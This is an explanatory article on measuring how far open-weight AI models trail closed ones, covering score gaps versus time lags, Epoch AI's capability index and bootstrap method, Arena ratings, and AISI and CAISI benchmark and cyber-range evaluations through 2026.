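# Is open-source AI progress accelerating? How to judge claims of rapid capability gains

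## What would count as open-source AI speeding up?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine the model's output for a given input. Other people can then download the model and run it on their own machines. The Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI are open-weight. Closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude models, stay on their developers' computers, and users can reach them only through an app or a programming interface.

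Journalists and developers often call open-weight models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more than the weights. Under its definition of open-source AI, a developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Someone who has only the weights can run and adjust a model but cannot inspect or repeat its training. According to the initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, volunteers who tested the definition passed Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5, and failed Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral, which lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both.

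Open weights also come with different permissions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, labels Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 "unrestricted" and Google's Gemma 4 31B "restricted use", and has another label for weights that nobody may use commercially. These terms matter a lot to a company building a product, but less to the question of how capable the best downloadable model is. Claims about the pace of "open-source AI" are nearly always about open-weight models.

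### Benchmarks, indexes and frontiers

Those claims rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, has 66 tasks that a model must carry out at a computer's command line, and an automatic test marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. One benchmark covers a narrow range of skills, so analysts combine several into a composite index. People in this debate most often quote the Intelligence Index, published by the company Artificial Analysis. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 is a weighted average of nine benchmarks, with a quarter of the weight each on knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also gives each model a single score. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the score comes from a statistical model that estimates the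 ability of AI models and the difficulty of benchmarks together.

Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that treating the gap between open and closed models as one number hides which capabilities the models actually have. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Jamie Dborin (2026), founder of the AI company Doubleword, measured how far open models trailed closed ones on 18 benchmarks. Dborin found that the lag on coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other benchmarks had grown moderately. Open models can therefore catch up on some tasks and fall further behind on others in the same year.

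The frontier at a given date is the best score that any released model has reached by then. Closed and open models each have their own frontier. Plotted against time, each looks like a staircase, because it stays flat until a better model raises it and never falls. Laboratories may have reached a score earlier with models they kept private.

The most capable AI models have usually been closed, but closed products don't lead in every kind of software. RedMonk (2026), a software industry analyst firm, says closed products led in operating systems, virtualization and mobile software while open ones tried to catch up, and open projects led in web servers, programming languages, containers and big data. It places AI models in the first group.

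There are two ways to measure how far behind the open frontier is, and the difference between them causes much of the confusion in this subject. The score gap is the difference in points between the best closed and the best open-weight model on the same day. The lag is how long ago the best closed model had the score that the best open-weight model has now. Epoch AI calls these the vertical and horizontal gaps, after the directions in which they are measured on a chart. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the lag as D − T, where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached at least the same score.

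*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a score gap of 31 points. The lag was 93 days, counted from when a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, reached Kimi's level.

A week earlier, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* had compared the same two models on the Intelligence Index, where they scored 65 and 47. The gap of 18 points is 28% of the leader's score, compared with 8% on Raschka's index. The two indexes use different tests and scales, so a gap in points or per cent means little without knowing which index it comes from. The time lag is more reliable in one respect, because rescaling an index changes the score gaps but not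 the order of the models or the date on which a closed model first reached a given level. Changing the tests can still alter the order and the date.

### Three claims that sound alike

On the day Moonshot publishes Kimi K3.1 Pro, someone might say that open-source AI is accelerating. That could mean at least three things.

Open-source AI speeding up may mean that the best open models are improving faster than before, regardless of how closed models are doing. Supporting that claim requires a series of dated record scores from open models, showing that the best score now rises by more points a year than it used to. Kimi's 337 is only one of those scores, so it can't show whether progress has sped up.

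Speeding up may mean that open models' lag behind closed models is shrinking. Judging this requires comparing the two, because the speed of open models alone doesn't show whether the gap is closing. Raschka's figures for release-day lag, which is the lag on the day a model's weights become public, offer some support. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, but two models are thin evidence for a trend.

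Speeding up may also mean that more developers reach a given level of capability, and reach it sooner after the first one did. One company's release is little evidence of that. Testing it requires counting the other developers that have matched Kimi's score of 337 and recording when they did. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December with a score of 323, so four weeks after Kimi's release no American developer had matched it with open weights. The number of models is not a substitute for the number of developers at a given level. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and about 200 of them account for nearly half of all downloads, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026).

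Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, likewise treats the size of the lag, how fast it shrinks and the spread of new capabilities to a wider public as separate questions. Public claims are less careful. The prediction in Dborin's title is about the lag. A trend line through the Intelligence Index results, extended forward, reached zero on 3 December 2026, the same day for which Raschka found a lag of 93 days on his index. Dborin did not trust the line, because the average lag over his 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also makes a claim about time. It divides the recent history of language models into three eras and reports that in each era open models matched the first leading closed model in half the time this had taken in the era before. The Open Source Initiative, by contrast,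 repeats a Mozilla estimate that the gap on certain tasks has narrowed to 3% by some measures. This is a gap in scores and can't be read as a lag, because 3% may be a few weeks' progress or a year's.

Nathan Lambert, who builds fully open models at the research institute Ai2, accepts the first claim's premise but rejects the second claim. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) observes that every four to six months, a strong open-weight release sets off talk that open models are closer to the frontier than ever. He agrees that open models keep getting much better but denies that they are gaining on the best closed models, and puts the gap at a steady six months or so.

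### How speed and lag are connected

A little algebra shows why these positions are compatible. Let C(t) be the best closed score at date t and O(t) the best open score. The lag L(t) is then the number that satisfies

O(t) = C(t − L(t)).

The date t − L(t) is the day on which the closed frontier stood where the open frontier stands today; call it the matching date. Differentiating both sides with the chain rule gives

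O′(t) = C′(t − L(t)) × (1 − L′(t)).

The left side is the speed of the open frontier, in points a year. The first factor on the right is the closed frontier's speed on the matching date, and the second is the rate at which the matching date moves forward. L′ is the rate of change of the lag, so it is negative when the lag shrinks, zero when it holds steady, and positive when it grows. Real frontiers rise in steps, so the equation applies to smooth trends drawn through them, not to any single week.

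If the lag is constant, L′ is zero and the second factor is one, so the open frontier moves at the speed the closed frontier had one lag earlier. When closed models speed up, open models speed up a few months later but remain just as many months behind. Acceleration in open models is therefore not by itself evidence that they are catching up.

The open frontier can also catch up without accelerating. Suppose the closed frontier climbs a steady 12 points a year while the lag shrinks by three months every year. L′ is then −0.25, and the open frontier climbs at 12 × 1.25, or 15 points a year. That is faster than the closed frontier, but the rate is constant. For the open frontier to accelerate, either the closed frontier must have accelerated earlier or the lag must shrink at an increasing rate.

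The lag also cannot grow faster than one day per day, because the open frontier never falls. It grows at that rate when no better open-weight model appears, since O′ is then zero and the matching date does not change. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag went from 64 days on 4 November to 93 days on 3 December without any change in the model.

The third claim needs its own evidence because the equation doesn't include the number of developers. O(t) is the score of the single best open-weight model, so one strong company can keep the lag short while the others fall behind. A dozen developers could also reach the same level as one another while staying a constant distance behind the closed frontier.

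Under the same definitions, the score gap is C(t) − C(t − L), the amount the closed frontier has risen over the last L units of time. This equals the frontier's average speed over that period multiplied by the lag, L.

### An illustrative example

In this invented example, the closed frontier has been rising at 8 index points a year. At month 0, when it stands at 100, it speeds up to 15 points a year. Epoch AI found this kind of acceleration in the overall frontier in 2024. Open models are six months behind throughout.

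| Month | Closed frontier | Open frontier | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 96 | 92 | 4 | 6 months |
| 0 | 100 | 96 | 4 | 6 months |
| 3 | 103.75 | 98 | 5.75 | 6 months |
| 6 | 107.5 | 100 | 7.5 | 6 months |
| 12 | 115 | 107.5 | 7.5 | 6 months |

For the first six months after the change, the open frontier keeps rising at 8 points a year because it is still following the closed frontier's earlier, slower progress. The score gap widens from 4 points to 7.5. At month 6, the open frontier reaches the score at which closed models sped up. From then on, it also rises at 15 points a year, and the gap stays at 7.5.

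At month 12, three commentators could describe open models differently and all be right. Open models are accelerating in that their speed has nearly doubled, keeping pace in that their lag is still six months, and falling behind in that the score gap has almost doubled. To hold that gap at 4 points, they would have had to cut the lag from six months to 3.2. Even if they had cut it to four months, the gap would have grown from 4 points to 5.

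The same arithmetic is a useful check on published figures. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 ECI points, which together imply that the closed frontier was rising by 24 points a year. Going by Epoch's own scores, the rate was much slower, at about 13 points a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 (150.0) to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 (159.4). The mismatch comes largely from how Epoch defines catching up. It counts an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin, whereas the 8-point gap is a plain difference between scores. When Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher, the lag was six months, which implies about 16 points a year and is much closer to the rate calculated from its scores.

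## How is the lag between open and closed models measured?

To measure the lag, analysts put all the models on one scale of capability, then work out how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open-weight model. Both steps involve choices that can change the answer by months.

### Putting every model on one scale

A single benchmark is a poor ruler for long comparisons. The best models come close to full marks within years or even months, after which their scores hardly differ, and evaluators seldom run every model on every test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around both problems by combining results from many benchmarks. Their method predicts the score of a model m on a benchmark b with the formula

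score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C_m is the model's ability, and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the predicted score between 0% and 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α_b, sets how fast the predicted score rises with ability.

Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML, a set of machine-learning coding tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 points on ARC-AGI.

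Turning the formula round gives the ability that a score implies:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α,

where p is the score. A model that gets 59% on WeirdML comes out at about 150, and so does a different model that gets 72% on ARC-AGI. The two have no test in common, yet an analyst can now compare them. The formula also shows why easy benchmarks stop being useful. When a model scores around 50% on ARC-AGI, one more ECI point is worth about five percentage points. At 98% it is worth only 0.4, so an error of one percentage point in the benchmark result throws the ability estimate off by nearly two and a half ECI points. If the frontier rises by 15 points a year, that is two months of progress.

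Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so a computer estimates them together with the abilities. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and searched for the values that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. This works because many models have taken more than one benchmark. If enough models have taken both an old benchmark and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is, so a model that took only the new one can be placed on the same scale as much older models. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

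The method is related to item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Traditional item response theory uses right and wrong answers to single questions. Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's average score instead, because results for single questions often aren't public. They acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions were the same.

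The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) analyzes results on individual tasks. It models the chance that a model solves a task as σ(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty, with no slope term. CAISI weights five domains equally (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), so adding another mathematics test does not increase the overall weight of mathematics.

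Artificial Analysis also has an index of this kind, the Progress Index v1. The company's *AI Trends* describes it as an item response theory estimate of general capability across the company's evaluations. Artificial Analysis uses it to compare open-weight and closed models over time. The company's Intelligence Index is a weighted average, so it allows a fair comparison only between models that took the same tests.

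The zero point and unit size of any such scale are arbitrary. For example, adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an ability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. Epoch rescales these scores to 130 and 150, so one original unit equals about 24 ECI points. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that only differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the task length, in human working time, that AI models could handle in tests by the evaluation group METR. By that conversion, a gap of 8 points means that the best closed models can handle tasks about three times as long as the best open models can.

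A single ability score also hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. The lag can vary by field too. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, compared with the four months it had found for general capability in May.

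### Epoch's day-by-day calculation

In its May 2026 study, Epoch AI calculated the lag for each of the 148 days from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, it counted back to the last date when the best closed model was no better than that day's best open-weight model. On 22 April, for example, the best open-weight model was Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had released two days earlier and which scored 151.6. Among closed models, GPT-5 set a record of 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.5 on 18 November. Going by the scores alone, the last date was therefore 17 November, so Kimi's lag on 22 April was 156 days.

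Each model's score is an estimate, so Epoch used a technique called the bootstrap to see how far the scores might be off. A computer draws a new set of benchmark results at random from the real set, so that some results appear more than once and others not at all. It then re-estimates every model's score from the new set. Repeating this many times gives each model a range of scores.

Epoch compared the open and closed models within each of these random sets because a new draw can move many recent models up or down together. If Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro both rise by four points in the same draw, the difference between them hasn't changed. Their separate ranges, 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi K2.6 and 150.8 to 161.4 for Gemini 3 Pro, overlap almost entirely but don't show these shared movements.

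Under Epoch's rule, an open model has caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the paired samples. Epoch found the most recent date on which the closed record-holder was a model that the open one has caught up with, counted the days since then, and averaged the result over the whole period. This gave the average lag of four months reported in the previous section. The average was six months when the open model's main score had to be strictly higher. The average score gap, which doesn't depend on a rule about catching up, was 8 ECI points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

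The 5% rule sets a low bar for open models, since a model can lose 95 comparisons out of 100 and still count as level. Noisier scores also make the measured lag shorter. If the difference between two models' scores varies across the samples in a bell curve with standard deviation s, the weaker model wins at least 5% of the time as long as its average deficit is no more than 1.645 × s. Doubling the noise therefore doubles the deficit a model can have and still count as level under Epoch's rule.

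The table applies this to Kimi K2.6 on 22 April. The models' scores are Epoch's, but the noise levels are invented.

| Standard deviation of the difference | Largest deficit that counts as level | Strongest closed record-holder that Kimi matches | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.6 points | GPT-5 (150.0) | 156 days |
| 2 points | 3.3 points | GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2) | 77 days |
| 3 points | 4.9 points | GPT-5.3 Codex (155.9) | 63 days |
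| 4 points | 6.6 points | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7) | 0 days |

With a standard deviation of 4 points, Kimi would have no lag, even though it scored 6 points below the best closed model. A new open-weight model with few benchmark results tends to have a noisy score, so it can look closer to the frontier simply because evaluators know less about it. The opposite rule, requiring an open model to be significantly better than a closed one, would make the lag longer as noise increased.

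As the previous section showed, a lag of four months does not fit a gap of 8 points, and the uncertainty in the gap is too small to explain the mismatch. Closed models take 8/15 of a year, or 6.4 months, to rise by 8 points if they gain 15 points a year, which is close to the closed frontier's average rate on Epoch's scores since June 2024. The ends of the confidence interval, 7 and 11 points, correspond to 5.6 and 8.8 months, a range that includes six months but not four.

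The stricter figure is therefore the better estimate of how long ago closed models had the score that open models have now. The four-month figure measures how recent a closed model can be before the data clearly show it to be better than the best open one. Epoch adds that its estimate may still be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

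### Fixed thresholds and release days

Analysts can also measure the lag on individual benchmarks, without combining them into one scale. They set score thresholds on each benchmark, say every five percentage points. For each threshold, they measure the time from when the first closed model crosses it to when the first open-weight model does. This gives many lags, each tied to a specific pair of models.

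This method is easy to follow, and anyone can check a single entry, but the result depends on which models were tested. If the benchmark's operators never ran the open-weight model that would have crossed 40% first, the lag is measured to a later model and comes out too long. A strong model can also cross five thresholds on one benchmark at once. Treating these as five independent results would exaggerate how much the analyst knows, so it makes sense to count each pair of models only once per benchmark.

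Luck also affects the measured lag, because the first model to cross a threshold is often one that happened to score a little above its true level. If evaluators test 20 closed models and five open ones, the closed group has more chances of a lucky early crossing, which makes the lag look longer than it is.

Measuring the lag on release day, as Raschka does, is simpler still. It takes one subtraction of dates for each open-weight model that sets a new record for open models. yaroslavvb did this in June 2026 with version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index and found that 23 of 324 open models had set such a record. The lags ranged from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3. Release-day lags show open models at their best, because the lag then grows every day until the next record.

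Analysts need to be careful when they apply a new index to old, weak models. The index ranked Solar Mini above stronger open models of early 2024, such as Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B, so yaroslavvb left it out. Tests designed for the models of 2026 are so hard for those of 2024 that they all score near the bottom, where small chance differences decide their order. Benchmarks have the same weakness near full marks, at the other end of the S-shaped curve.

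DeepSeek V4 Pro's measured lag also depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the Intelligence Index, it was level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model then 2.2 months old. On CAISI's own selection of benchmarks, it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Both comparisons date the lag from the release of a similar closed model, so most of the difference must come from the tests and how the evaluators ran and combined them. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high.

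### Looking backward and looking forward

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model (a model that works through a problem at length before answering). On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that crossed several of the thresholds o1-preview had been the first to cross. The two releases were 130 days, or 4.3 months, apart. It is less clear which date this lag should be assigned to.

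The months between September 2024 and January 2025 can be assigned to either date. They are a backward-looking lag if assigned to January 2025, and show how old the closed frontier's level was when an open model reached it. If assigned to September 2024, they are a forward-looking lag, and show how long users of open models had to wait for what closed models could do at that time.

In terms of the lag L(t) from the previous section, the forward-looking lag F(s) for a date s is the number that satisfies

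F(s) = L(s + F(s)).

The forward-looking lag for a given day equals the backward-looking lag on the later day when open models catch up. The two measures give the same number for any day if the lag never changes, but if it is growing, today's forward-looking lag is longer than today's backward-looking lag, and nobody can yet know how long it is.

That makes recent forward-looking figures unreliable. By 28 May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro had been out for 35 days and no open-weight model had matched its score, so its forward-looking lag was more than 35 days, but nobody yet knew how much more. An analyst who leaves out such cases keeps only the ones in which open models caught up quickly.

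Suppose that closed laboratories make one advance every month, and that open models match half of these advances after three months and the other half after nine. The true average lag is six months. But among the advances of the past six months, open models can only have matched the ones that took three, so the average lag for matched advances is three months. The lag will therefore seem to have halved recently, whenever it is measured. Counting the unmatched advances as if open models had caught up today still makes the average lag too short.

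Backward-looking figures avoid this problem because every waiting time is complete when it enters the data. However, figures based on thresholds or release days would miss a standstill. If open-weight developers stopped making progress, no new waiting times would appear, and the last figure would stay on the chart unchanged. Epoch's day-by-day calculation is also backward-looking, but it would immediately show a steadily growing lag.

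### Why Epoch's three months and four months are hard to compare

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged three months since January 2023. In May 2026, it described the gap in its new study as slightly larger. Some of the difference is rounding. Epoch's more exact October figure was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, so an average of four months was already plausible then.

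The two studies also averaged the lag differently. Epoch averaged it over days in May and over score levels in October. For each level on the ECI scale, the October study measured the time between when closed models reached it and when open models did. Both studies treated an open model as having caught up if its score was not significantly lower than the closed model's. In October, for example, Epoch counted DeepSeek-V2 as having matched GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126.

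Averaging the lag over days can give a very different result from averaging it over score levels. If the closed frontier jumps by 10 points every six months and an open model matches each jump four months later, the lag averages four months over score levels but only 1.3 months over days. The daily average is lower because open models are level with the frontier for two months out of every six, and the lag starts again from zero when the next closed model appears.

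If every open model instead falls one point short, reaching 109 rather than 110, the average over levels rises only slightly, to 4.6 months, but the average over days rises to seven. This is because the best open model now never matches the latest closed one, so its lag is counted from an earlier date. Real frontiers move in smaller and less regular steps, so the effect on Epoch's figures is surely weaker. Still, it helps explain why relaxing the definition of a tie took two months off the result in May.

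The October method also leaves out levels that open models had not yet reached, because those lags have no end date. The best open-weight model with a score at the time was the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1, at 139.6. Closed models had since reached 150, so the average lag excluded the levels between those two scores. This is the problem of unfinished waits again, but it is milder here because the average covered nearly three years.

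Finally, the scores changed between the two studies. Epoch estimates all models' scores together, so new results can shift old scores. GPT-5's lead over that version of DeepSeek R1 was 10.4 points in the October data and 7.8 points in the May data. The May data also include a score for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight model from July 2025 that had no score in October. It was 4.2 points behind GPT-5. Epoch had warned in October that the gap at that time probably looked larger than it was, because several of the newest open models lacked enough test results.

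A rise in the estimated lag from three months to four is therefore not evidence that open models fell further behind. To find out whether the lag has changed, an analyst would have to apply the same rule to the same set of scores over the whole period.

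## Has the lag shrunk since 2023?

The lag has shrunk since 2023. Open models took well over a year to match GPT-4, while nearly all later estimates put the lag between two and ten months. Most of the decline came before February 2025, and analysts disagree about what has happened since.

### The long wait for GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. That July, Meta released Llama 2 70B, which Cloutier and colleagues call the first open model to approach the frontier. It was still far behind GPT-4, scoring 113 on Epoch's scale to GPT-4's 126. In 2024, TIME reported Epoch's finding that the best open model was about a year behind the best closed ones. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release.

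Epoch AI's October 2025 study described the same release very differently, rating Llama 3.1 405B on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model when Llama came out. Their scores of 128 and 130 were not statistically distinguishable, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only 33 days older. By this measure, the gap had closed, and it stayed closed until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

Both accounts can be right because the closed frontier rose by only 4 points in the 15 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so an open model that gained a few points could cut its lag by more than a year. Over the next 14 months, up to GPT-5, the closed frontier rose by 20 points. A one-year lag in mid-2024 therefore meant a gap of about 3 points, while a lag of four to six months in early 2026 meant a gap of 8. That gap is also no smaller than the earlier average, which Epoch estimated at 7 points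 for January 2023 to October 2025, with a wide 90% confidence interval of 0 to 14.

The slow start also explains how Epoch could report a lag of about a year in 2024 and later an average of 3.5 months for a period that began in January 2023. The long wait for an open model to match GPT-4 affected only some of the score levels in that average.

### The low point around DeepSeek R1

OpenAI's first reasoning models reopened the gap. On Epoch's scale, o1-mini was nearly 9 points above Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks with about 110 data points, found that the lag was smallest around the time of R1 and has grown since. It put the lag in 2026 at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. After DeepSeek V4 came out, an author commented on the study that the model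 had shortened the lag less than expected in the results so far.

Votes by human users show a similar trend. On the website Arena, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings like the Elo ratings of chess players. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the rating gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model at three dates. The last column converts a lead of d points into the share of comparisons that the closed model should win, using the standard Elo formula, 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

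| Date | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Lead | Expected wins for the closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | GPT-4 | Vicuna-13B | 174 points | 73% |
| August 2024 | not named | Llama 3.1 405B | 7 points | 51% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5 | 49 points | 57% |

Mixtral, WizardLM and Llama 3.1 405B narrowed the gap up to August 2024. Stanford HAI attributes the later widening to closed models such as o1-preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro. R1 interrupted that widening in February 2025, when it was only 5 points behind o1, the leading American model. The report also gives the leads as percentages, which fell from 15.2% to 0.5% and then rose to 3.4%, but these depend on the arbitrary zero point of the Arena scale. The win rates are more informative. In 2026, users still preferred the open model's answer in more than two out of five comparisons.

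### The Artificial Analysis series

On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, open models seem to have been furthest behind at the end of 2024. By yaroslavvb's calculations, their lag behind closed models on release day peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3, which only matched Claude 3 Opus, a closed model from March 2024. The lag then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months as four Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, began releasing models soon after the closed laboratories. The last lag in the series, which ends in June 2026, was 3.4 months, for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. That model scored 51, level with GPT-5.4 from March, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

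Epoch's scores don't support the 9.8-month peak. In the October 2025 data, DeepSeek V3 had 132.3 points and Claude 3 Opus had 126.8, so V3 was clearly the better model. The first closed models to pass V3's level were o1-preview and o1-mini, released 105 days before V3, which makes the lag 3.5 months. Even if V3's true score were 2.5 points lower, it would match Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the lag would be 6.2 months. The peak probably comes from the index's unreliable ranking of old, weak models.

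The low point, DeepSeek V4 Pro's 2.2 months in April 2026, is fragile too. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), published on 30 April, lists scores of 54 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, and 52 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kimi K2.6 came out four days before V4 Pro, so on those scores V4 Pro set no record and would not appear in the series. By June, Artificial Analysis had changed the index, and a score of 51 was enough for GLM-5.2 to set an open record.

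Some of the fall is probably real, since the score gap also narrowed. In April 2025, the best open-weight model was a March update of DeepSeek V3, which scored 22 points against 35 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A year later, the three open models released in one week had cut the gap from 13 points to 6, with GPT-5.5 leading at 60. The gap remained large on the hardest tests. The three open models solved 4% to 12% of CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, while GPT-5.5 solved 27%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many subjects, they scored 34% to 36%, against 44% for GPT-5.5.

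### General estimates from 2025 and 2026

yaroslavvb's release-day rule gives a different history when applied to Epoch's scores. After DeepSeek V3's 105 days in December 2024, OpenAI raised the closed frontier with o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August. On 1 December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 and was still just below o3, by then 229 days old. Kimi K2.5 passed o3 in January 2026 but not GPT-5, which was 173 days old. In April, Kimi K2.6 brought the release-day lag down to 153 days. These lags come from two editions of Epoch's data, although each compares scores within one edition. They suggest that the lag grew during 2025 and shrank in early 2026, without returning to its level of December 2024.

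Government institutes found somewhat longer lags. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used other organizations' data and reported that the gap had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. Its American counterpart, CAISI, found an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it described as the usual gap between the American and Chinese frontiers.

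CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks chosen before it saw the results. The two private ones were a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and PortBench, in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language. V4 Pro was within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests, where both scored close to full marks. It was far behind on ARC-AGI-2 (46% against 79%), PortBench (44% against 78%) and a set of hacking challenges (32% against 71%). On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were released only about two months earlier.

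In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model's overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. This is weak evidence that the lag fell from eight months to six between April and June, because GLM-5.2 barely outperformed V4 Pro. On seven of the eight benchmarks they shared, their scores differed by about two percentage points or less, and GLM-5.2 did not always score higher. It had a clear lead only on the hacking challenges, with 39% against 32%. CAISI also listed no abstract reasoning test for GLM-5.2, although V4 Pro had trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 17 points on ARC-AGI-2. A slight difference in scores can change the estimated lag by four months, since GLM-5.2 would have been just over ten months behind if it had matched only GPT-5, as V4 Pro did.

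The software organization Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months by fitting trends to METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* reported the estimate in September 2026 and described it as in line with Epoch's four months. But Epoch's figure is six months under its stricter rule, so the agreement is weaker than it looks. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy.

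### Cyber skills and furniture assembly

AISI's cyber tests are the best evidence that the lag has shrunk recently, because AISI kept the tasks the same. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported results on 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software or breaking encryption. The easiest are meant for technically skilled beginners and the hardest for people with ten years' experience in cybersecurity. AISI had 96 tasks by then but used the 70 that allowed comparison with earlier models. Each model had five attempts at each task, and each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

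At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The institute also has cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack without human help. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and not the best closed model of its time. V4 Pro's lag on this range was therefore longer than AISI's headline figure of four to seven months. AISI gives the ranges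 less weight than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stops because it lacks the hacking skill to continue or because it has lost track of a long task.

CAISI used different tests and independently matched GLM-5.2's cyber skills to the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. The agreement between the two institutes makes the four-month lag estimate more credible than most in this field.

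AISI had already observed some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, with two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. Epoch AI's October estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag is for GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. That places GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier as it stood before the release of GPT-5.5.

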